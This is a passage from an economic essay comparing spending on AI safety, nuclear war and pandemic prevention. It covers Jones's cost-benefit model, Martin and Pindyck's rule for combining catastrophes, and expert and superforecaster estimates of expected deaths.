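The last row adds a future population as large as today's. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, because newborns have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value of avoiding extinction, equivalent to a longtermist multiplier of 3. The budget less than doubles, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and is harder to give up.

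To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%. When he raised the top of the range for extinction risk from 2% to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a budget of zero fell to 12.8%. These shares are only weak estimates of probability, because Jones treats every value within a range as equally likely. An AI risk of 0.1% gets the same weight as one of 1.9%, and he offers no evidence that spending is as likely to remove 90% of the risk as to remove 10%.

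In an interview with Stanford's business school, he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson (2026), who wrote up the interview, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

### When the best budget is zero

A third of the simulations recommend spending nothing at all, rather than a small amount, because of the shape of the risk formula. The first dollar does the most good and every later dollar does less. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, none of them are. Jones's condition for spending nothing is:

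**α × φδ₀ × discounted value of life < 1**

At the baseline, α is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or 6.93. The removable risk, φδ₀, is 0.5%. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left instead of 40 when the risk arrives, and because of discounting. The product is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122 = 4.2, so the model recommends spending. (Jones uses a rougher approximation for α and gets 3.)

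Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one can reduce the budget to zero. If money could remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, the product would be 0.85. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.42. Someone can therefore accept Jones's framework and still oppose spending because they think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone or doubt that anyone knows how to prevent it.

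His formula also assumes that money can only reduce the risk. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten) discusses the paper. One commenter on the post was very concerned about what spending $100 billion a year would do, and pointed out that many people who work on AI safety accuse one another of making the danger worse.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

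The baseline budget is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Paying 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per person at $85,000 a year. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, so they should not accept the trade. The budget also contradicts Jones's own quick calculation, in which removing the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000.

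The cause seems to be that the model mixes years with ten-year periods. It uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares 180 years of consumption with the sacrifice as if the sacrifice lasted only one year. A life valued at $10 million is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption, not 180. I checked the published results for periods of 5, 10 and 20 years, and they all match the formula with this mismatch.

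 Correcting the units has the same effect on the baseline answer as dividing the extinction risk by ten.

Jones's results therefore still hold, but for larger risks. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP for an extinction risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the first-dollar test gives 0.42 instead of 4.2, and the best budget is zero. Many more of the simulations would also give a best budget of zero.

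Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who reads those figures as the chance of extinction within a decade can still justify Jones's large AI safety budgets, though existential risk also includes outcomes that leave people alive.

Smaller budgets are easier to defend. In his 2026 talk, Jones called it "easy to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. At $10 million per life, that spending breaks even if it prevents 10,000 expected deaths. If 330 million Americans each face a 1% risk, it would have to remove about 0.3% of that risk. In Jones's baseline formula, the first $100 billion removes only about 0.12%, but he chose the formula's inputs by imagining what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. The first $100 billion could easily remove more,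 since Shulman and Thornley say the field receives under $100 million a year. It could also remove less if there aren't enough good projects to fund.

### The same test for a smaller disaster

Jones notes that his framework could apply to other existential risks, such as asteroids. It can also apply to disasters that most people survive. Someone who cares only about their own survival would weigh a 1% chance of extinction the same as a disaster that is certain to kill 1% of people at random, because each gives them a 1% chance of dying. For such disasters, the formula can therefore replace the extinction risk with the probability of the disaster multiplied by the share of people it kills.

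A 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1% of the population, or 82 million people worldwide, would give each person a 0.1% risk of death. The table compares this with the risk from AI, keeping Jones's other inputs the same.

| | AI at Jones's baseline | Smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 1% | 10% |
| Share killed | 100% | 1% |
| Risk of death per person | 1% | 0.1% |
| First-dollar test as published | 4.2 | 0.42 |
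| First-dollar test with consistent units | 0.42 | 0.042 |

AI passes the published version of the test, while society spends nothing on the smaller disaster. This result assumes that money is no better at preventing the smaller disaster than at making AI safe. The smaller disaster would also pass if a year's GDP removed 81% of the removable risk instead of 50%. If money could remove all of the risk rather than half, a year's GDP would only need to remove 56% of it.

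With consistent units, both kinds of spending fail the test. To pass, AI safety spending would have to be 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes, and spending on the smaller disaster 24 times as effective. The correction doesn't change the comparison between them. The smaller disaster is a tenth as dangerous to each person, so a dollar has to remove ten times as large a share of that risk to do the same good.

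The 24-fold improvement is on a very small effect, since Jones's inputs imply that the first $10 billion removes only about 0.01% of a risk. A 0.1% risk of death for 330 million Americans means 330,000 expected deaths, and preventing them all would be worth $3.3 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore break even if it removed 0.3% of the risk, for example by having about a 1 in 300 chance of stopping a pandemic.

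The substitution also leaves out harm to survivors. Jones's model doesn't need to include this harm, because extinction leaves no survivors. But a disaster that kills 1% of people would cause grief and job losses among the other 99%, so the test undervalues preventing it.

### Passing is not the same as ranking first

A programme that passes a cost-benefit test ranks first only if a dollar spent on it does more good than a dollar spent on anything else. Suppose the United States values each life at $10 million and has $10 billion to spend on either AI safety or reducing the risk of the smaller disaster.

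| | Expected American deaths | Share of risk removed | Deaths prevented | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 3.3 million | 0.1% | 3,300 | 3.3 |
| Smaller disaster | 330,000 | 3% | 9,900 | 9.9 |

The shares of risk that each programme removes are invented. Both programmes pass comfortably, but the one aimed at the smaller disaster ranks first, even though AI threatens ten times as many lives. If the AI programme removed 1% of its risk instead, its ratio would be 33 and it would rank first. Showing that AI safety is worth far more than governments spend on it therefore doesn't show that it should come before biosecurity.

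The field that deserves the biggest budget is also not necessarily the best place for the next dollar. In Jones's results, making safety spending more effective lowers the best budget from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because the job takes less money. A cheap and effective vaccine programme might likewise deserve only a small budget and still be the best use of the next dollar.

### Why catastrophes can't always be judged one at a time

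*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that even a correct benefit-cost ratio for each risk may not be enough to decide which ones to prevent. Preventing one major catastrophe could cost enough to make people noticeably poorer, and any further spending would then be a greater hardship.

In the simplest example, each of two catastrophes would halve future consumption. If only one threatened, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If both threatened, they would give up 40% to prevent either one, because the other might leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. They would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the sum of 80%. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35%, each project looks worthwhile, since people would give up 40% for it. Doing both is better than doing neither, but doing only one is better than doing both.

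For a longer list of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of preventing each one by *w*, the largest share of consumption people would permanently give up to be rid of it. The cost is τ, the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for prevention. They convert both into changes in welfare:

**B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1**

The exponent contains η, which measures how much more a dollar matters to people as they get poorer. It has to be above 1 here, and economists often use values from 2 to 5. The government should then choose the set of projects with the highest score:

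**score = (1 + the sum of B) ÷ (the product of (1 + K))**

When a society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add up while the costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. Preventing X costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, so K = 0.5 and B = 1. Preventing Y or Z costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths, so each has K = 0.25 and B = 0.6. Each of the three projects passes on its own. The table gives the score for every combination, including some that Martin and Pindyck leave out.

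| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Y or Z alone | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| X alone | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| X and either Y or Z | 2.6 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

Suppose a government faces catastrophes X, Y and Z. If it could prevent only one, it should choose X, but its best plan is to prevent Y and Z and accept the risk of X. If it started with X and kept adding projects as long as they helped, it would stop at X and Y and miss the best combination. The only reliable method is to compare all 2ᴺ combinations of N catastrophes.

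Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real threats, not including AI, using costs and probabilities they describe as rough. With η = 2, the best plan prevents a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it also prevents a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. All seven projects had benefits above their costs at both values, so an analyst assessing them separately would have approved them all.

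### When the catastrophe kills people

The 2015 rule treats a catastrophe as a loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the model to disasters that kill some people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert a death into an equally bad loss of wealth. Studies typically put the VSL at about seven times lifetime consumption. With η = 2, a death is then as bad as losing 88% of one's wealth.

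They applied this to pandemics and economic slumps, with η = 3. If pandemics arrive every 50 years on average and kill an average of 4% of people, society would give up about 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate them. About 40% of that amount is due to the threat of economic slumps, which would leave people less able to bear another disaster. In a second scenario, where pandemics arrive twice as often and slumps also do more damage overall, society would give up 18%.

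Martin and Pindyck base the 4% on the American death rate in the 1918 flu, but the flu killed only about 675,000 Americans, or roughly 0.65% of the population. With that death rate, their formula for the first scenario gives about 2% of consumption instead of 10%.

The rule that benefits add and costs multiply fails here, because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of welfare. A government has to calculate total welfare under each policy: preventing pandemics, slumps, both or neither.

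The 10% for pandemics and Jones's 15.8% for AI measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't mean that AI matters more. The pandemic figure is the most that society would pay to eliminate pandemics forever, and Martin and Pindyck think that greatly reducing the risk would cost far less. Jones's figure is a recommended budget for removing part of a single risk over ten years. The two models also treat the future differently. Martin and Pindyck discount later welfare at 5% a year but include a growing population, so they don't strictly take the present-generation view.

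Martin and Pindyck warn that the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, overstates what a country would pay to save a large part of its population. At $9 million to $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about $3,000 trillion, which is nearly four times the present value of American GDP over the next 40 years and more than any society could pay. But when they cut the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three, society would still give up 4% to 9% of consumption to eliminate pandemics. This result also assumes that pandemics kill 4% of people on average.

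### When a government needs a ranking

If programmes are small compared with the economy and don't interfere with one another, and the government can raise the money, it should fund every programme that passes a cost-benefit test, without ranking them. These conditions roughly hold for the package that Shulman and Thornley propose, which would cost less than 0.2% of GDP a year. Cutting consumption by that much hardly changes how much people value an extra dollar.

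Budgets as large as Jones's can change which other programmes are worth funding. If AI safety already took 15.8% of income, his assumptions imply that giving up another dollar would hurt about 1.4 times as much as it does now. A biosecurity programme with benefits of 1.3 times its cost would be worth funding on its own, but not once the AI programme was in place. Many small programmes can have the same effect together. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces a long list of identical threats, and preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%. With η = 2, society should prevent only 17 of them.

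More often, a government needs a ranking because its budget is fixed, or because it is short of researchers or political attention. Donors are nearly always in this position. They should compare what the next dollar does in each field, fund the best option until its returns fall to those of the second best, and then divide the money between them. If every field reached its ideal budget, the last dollar would do equal good everywhere and no field would rank first. Whether AI safety outranks biosecurity therefore depends on how much is already spent on each, and the order can change as funding grows.

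The value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't affect how the programmes rank if saving lives is their only benefit. Suppose $10 million prevents three expected deaths through AI safety and two through biosecurity. AI safety then does 50% more good per dollar, whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million. The VSL determines whether either programme is worth funding, but their ranking depends on how many people each risk is likely to kill and how many of those deaths an extra dollar prevents.

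## Which risks do forecasters expect to kill the most people?

There is little historical evidence for estimating how many people AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic will kill. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and only one war has involved nuclear attacks. Rankings by expected deaths therefore rest mainly on forecasts. The newest forecasts, from June 2026, compare AI with all other causes combined. A 2022 forecasting tournament covered AI, nuclear war and pathogens separately, and distinguished extinction from catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people. Its superforecasters, who have proved accurate on short-range questions, thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction but less likely to cause a catastrophe. Under their forecasts, whether AI or nuclear war has the higher expected death toll depends on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction.

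### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey repeated in waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 AI experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The largest group of experts was research staff at policy think tanks, and the rest were computer scientists, industry professionals and economists.

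The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered for different scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

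| AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of such a catastrophe means at least 16 million expected deaths if it kills just over 10% of people, and 164 million if it kills everyone. A 10% chance means 82 million to 820 million. Some forecasters doubted that AI would kill as many as 10% of people, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first.

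The median expert attributed about 30% of all risk of a catastrophe this size to AI under slow progress, and about 67% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for everything except AI. Under slow progress, the risk from AI was 2%, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5% for everything else. So the experts seem to think rapid progress adds a lot of risk from AI without changing the other risks much. AI ranks first under rapid progress unless the other catastrophes are much deadlier, but under slow progress nuclear war alone could account for more than AI's 2%.

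The categories overlap, though. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw the main alternatives as substantial risks in their own right. If an AI system helps someone design a pathogen that kills a billion people, the deaths could count towards either AI or pandemics, and either better safeguards on the AI or better protective equipment might have prevented them. Work outside AI safety could therefore also reduce some of the risk attributed to AI.

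Combining the two scenarios into one forecast requires estimating how likely each is. A person who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats everything else as slow would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. LEAP's own results on this are hard to use. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that an earlier wave asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, and that the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose "rapid" might be nearly certain that rapid progress won't happen. Another forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI. If that is right, the 2% is too high for a world where AI stalls.

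Panellists also forecast much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. These events hardly affect a ranking by deaths, because a 62% chance of 50 deaths is only 31 expected deaths. They matter more as possible warnings. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035.

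The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no new catastrophe forecasts from it.

Another survey from June 2026 looks more alarming, but nobody can convert its percentages into expected deaths because its definition of catastrophe isn't limited to deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged all 24 of the AI risks they considered more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even with pragmatic mitigations in place. Five risks, including inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale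 damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe.

### Ord's estimates

Before 2022, the most widely used comparison came from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, including 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics. On his numbers, AI is a hundred times as great an existential risk as nuclear war.

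We can infer little about deaths from that ratio, so his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war is more useful on the present-generation view. If only a fifth of his AI catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill no one, AI kills an expected 2% of humanity. Full-scale nuclear war would match that if it killed 40% of people. If half of the AI catastrophes kill everyone, the war would have to kill everyone to match AI's expected deaths.

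Some critics think Ord's figure for pandemics is too high. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* says that leading effective altruists overestimate the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100, which they put at 1% to 3.3%. Its author struggled to get them to say directly what the threat was supposed to be.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, sharing arguments and trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for good written reasoning. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it also paid participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers, a method called *reciprocal scoring*.

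The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecast of the chance of each by 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figures from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The expert columns show AI experts' forecasts for AI, nuclear experts' forecasts for nuclear war and biorisk experts' forecasts for pathogens.

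| | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The pathogen figures have the weakest basis. The institute worried that discussing how a pathogen might kill billions of people would spread dangerous ideas, so it asked for those forecasts only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The main tournament asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of people within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 4% for engineered pathogens and 3.63% for natural ones, and biorisk experts put it at 10.25% and 8.14%.

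Forecasters gave much lower figures for extinction than for catastrophe, partly because they thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. They argued that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in deserts or on remote islands. Those with higher forecasts for AI replied that it might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or destroy something everyone needs to live as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

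Forecasters disagreed about how to estimate the risk of nuclear war from history. Some started from zero nuclear catastrophes since 1945, some from the one or two times a country had used nuclear weapons on people, and others from Cold War near misses. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. For natural pathogens, the historical rate that teams cited most often implied a 20–24% chance of one killing more than 1% of people by 2100. Most forecasters gave much lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

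### When nuclear war overtakes AI

The tournament didn't ask for expected deaths, but its medians allow a rough calculation. Let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe, *E* the chance of extinction, and *s* the average share of people who die in a catastrophe short of extinction. Then:

**expected share of humanity killed = E + s × (C − E)**

For the superforecasters, this gives 0.38% + 1.75% × *s* for AI and 0.074% + 3.926% × *s* for nuclear war. When *s* is 0, AI's figure is 0.306 percentage points higher because its extinction risk is higher. But as *s* rises from 0 to 1, nuclear war's figure increases by 2.176 points more than AI's. The two are equal when *s* = 0.306 ÷ 2.176, or about 14%.

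By definition, *s* can't be below 10%. If it is between 10% and 14%, AI kills more people in expectation, and above 14% nuclear war does. The average would fall in that narrow range only if nearly all catastrophes killed just over a tenth of humanity. Nuclear war could easily kill a larger share, since some estimates put deaths from famine after a US-Russian war at several billion. On the superforecasters' numbers, nuclear war probably has the highest expected death toll.

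The same formula gives expected deaths for each risk. The table uses a population of 8.2 billion and the same *s* for every risk, and it combines engineered and natural pathogens.

| Forecasters | Share killed short of extinction (*s*) | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10% | 46 million | 38 million | 16 million |
| Superforecasters | 30% | 74 million | 103 million | 45 million |
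| Superforecasters | 50% | 103 million | 167 million | 74 million |
| Experts | 10% | 320 million | 106 million | 106 million |
| Experts | 30% | 467 million | 228 million | 153 million |
| Experts | 50% | 615 million | 351 million | 199 million |

On the superforecasters' numbers, pathogens are expected to kill fewer people than AI whenever both have the same *s*. But if AI catastrophes short of extinction killed 10% of people on average, pathogens would have the higher expected death toll once pandemics short of extinction killed more than 30% on average. The table also leaves out pandemics that kill less than a tenth of humanity, which are far more likely than the ones it includes.

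On the experts' forecasts, AI has a higher expected death toll than nuclear war or pathogens whenever *s*, the share of people killed in a catastrophe short of extinction, is the same for all three. If *s* were only 10% for AI, AI would kill an expected 3.9% of humanity. Nuclear catastrophes short of extinction would have to kill 45% of people to match that. Pathogens would fall just short even if every pathogen catastrophe killed everyone, because the biorisk experts put the total chance of such a catastrophe at 3.85%. Nuclear war and pathogens have equal expected death tolls when *s* is about 10% for both, and nuclear war has the higher toll when *s* is above that.

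Experts and superforecasters disagree much more about AI than about nuclear war. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5.6 times the superforecasters' estimate, while nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at only twice theirs. Someone who trusts the AI experts on AI will rank AI first, whichever group they trust on nuclear war, but anyone who trusts the superforecasters on AI instead will probably rank nuclear war first.

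Whether future generations count also makes more difference to the superforecasters' ranking. With a very large longtermist multiplier, only extinction counts, and the superforecasters think AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. Leaving out future generations can therefore move nuclear war from second place to first. But even slight concern for the future reverses this. A multiplier of 2.2 on extinction is enough to put AI first again if *s* is 30%, and 3.6 is enough if *s* is 50%.

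If the cut-off is 2050 instead of 2100, the superforecasters' forecasts imply more deaths from nuclear war than from AI. Their medians are 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction from nuclear weapons, compared with 0.73% and 0.03% for AI. Even when *s* is only 10%, nuclear war kills nearly twice as many people in expectation. The experts still put AI first by a wide margin. The earlier date is arguably the more relevant one on the present-generation view, because far more of the people alive today will still be living in 2050 than in 2100.

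All these results are approximations, because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median of the difference. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0%, 2% and 0.1%. Subtracting the median for extinction (0.1%) from the median for catastrophe (2%) gives a 1.9% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. But subtracting each forecaster's figures first gives 1%, 0% and 9.9%, with a median of 1%.

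Expected deaths also depend on the size of the highest forecasts, which medians ignore. In the same example, the average chance of catastrophe is 4.3%, more than double the median. Participants disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, so using averages would probably raise expected deaths from AI more than those from nuclear war. The 14% crossover is therefore only approximate. It mainly shows that the superforecasters' estimates for the two risks are close enough that their ranking depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill.

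### How forecasters would divide the money

The institute also asked participants three questions about how they would divide resources among the risks. The resources were an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a scenario where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in surveys before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second on the $50 billion question after the tournament. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

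This is consistent with a difference between the best total budget and the best use of the next dollar. But the questions were also about different risks. The $10,000 was for reducing existential risk, where the superforecasters rated AI highest, while the $50 billion was for reducing catastrophic risk, where they rated nuclear war highest. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be for putting AI first when only people alive today count.

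### Reasons to doubt the numbers

People's estimates of very unlikely events depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether experts' estimates for AI might reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers one sees. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this on them.

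If anchoring inflated every risk by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so some of the distortion may cancel out when the risks are compared. But anchoring could easily have affected the AI estimates more, because nuclear forecasters have decades of near misses to draw on and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

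The choice of experts is a more serious problem for AI's lead. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading risk. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. It is hard to tell whether this bias raised or lowered the estimate for each risk. The nuclear experts' extinction estimate was 5.5 times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, so the experts' ties to effective altruism didn't simply lead them to copy his numbers.

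Participants also put in uneven effort. Some who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and gradually lost motivation. This may be one reason few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade one another.

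Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% instead of 12%, and of extinction at 0.24% instead of 3%. The lower extinction figure especially weakens AI's lead in expected deaths, which depends largely on extinction. But this top fifth was only five people, and high scorers also gave lower estimates for the other risks. Skill at predicting other people's forecasts also may not carry over to predicting catastrophes or extinction.

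The evidence on shorter forecasts is better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts covered hours to years, not decades, and showed systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, wants to track risk forecasts over time, as economists have tracked inflation forecasts since the 1960s. He said in 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that this would show how people's beliefs about the risks were changing. Such tracking won't show for a long time whose forecasts for 2100 were right.

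The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which weakens the case for automatically preferring the superforecasters. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

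Participants in a later study also underestimated AI progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, participants didn't expect these capabilities until at least 2030, but AI systems had already achieved some of them.

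The age of the 2022 forecasts is therefore the best reason to doubt the superforecasters' ranking. The superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. Without that condition, the same people's median was 0.225%. The condition raised AI experts' forecast from 2% to 6%.

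A smaller change would be enough to alter the order. If the superforecasters' two figures for AI rose by a factor of 1.9 and their nuclear figures stayed the same, AI would match or exceed nuclear war in expected deaths at every shared value of *s*. Their chance of an AI catastrophe would then be 4%, the same as their chance of a nuclear one. The LEAP experts' medians reach 4% if rapid progress has a 25% chance and everything else counts as slow. This comparison mixes two panels with different members, and new forecasts for nuclear war might also be higher. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so the experts don't need to share those leaders' expectations to put AI level with nuclear war.

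## How much do smaller pandemics add to the case for biosecurity?

Covid had killed about 27 million people by the end of 2023, roughly 0.3% of humanity. Neither of the main comparisons so far would count a repeat of it, because Shulman and Thornley's package calculation starts at 5 billion deaths and the 2022 tournament's catastrophe forecasts start at a tenth of the world's population. Including pandemics below those thresholds raises biosecurity's value a lot, but nobody knows how much, because published estimates of expected deaths from natural pandemics differ by a factor of ten. All but the lowest of these estimates would put pandemics ahead of AI in expected deaths on the superforecasters' numbers, but AI stays ahead on the AI experts' numbers.

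### Why pandemics are different

Pandemics vary in size, and many of the same defences work against all of them. A wastewater monitoring network, a stockpile of respirators or a spare vaccine factory is useful against a virus that would kill 10 million people and against one that would kill a billion. The overlap isn't perfect, since a vaccine that takes six months to reach most people would help much less against a pathogen that causes most of its deaths in the first three. There is less overlap for AI takeover, which people who worry about it usually picture as a single event with no milder version. AI can cause smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks on power grids, but fixing the software that let an attacker in does little to stop a more capable system from seeking control.

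A government can also estimate some of the benefits of biosecurity from past outbreaks, which it can't do for AI takeover. *Global health 2050*, a report by a Lancet commission, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 flu and Covid, all far less deadly than Covid. For *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600.

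### The Covid-scale argument

Shulman and Thornley use this history to argue that their biosecurity measures would be worth funding even if they did nothing about the worst pandemics:

1. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers.
2. Cutting the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year.
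3. The biosecurity measures cost slightly less than that, at about $30 billion a year.
4. Pandemics as bad as Covid have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. A cut of 0.2pp would remove a fifth of it, which they think is easily achievable.

This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, but it leaves little room for error about how well the measures work. They break even if they cut the risk of a Covid-scale pandemic by 0.19 percentage points. If they removed only a tenth of that risk, the protection would be worth about half of what they cost.

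Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion estimate also counts more than deaths. In October 2020, they expected 625,000 Americans to die from COVID-19. At $7 million each, those deaths would account for $4.4 trillion, so most of the $16 trillion would have to come from other losses. Those losses belong in a cost-benefit analysis, but they don't raise biosecurity in a ranking by lives saved.

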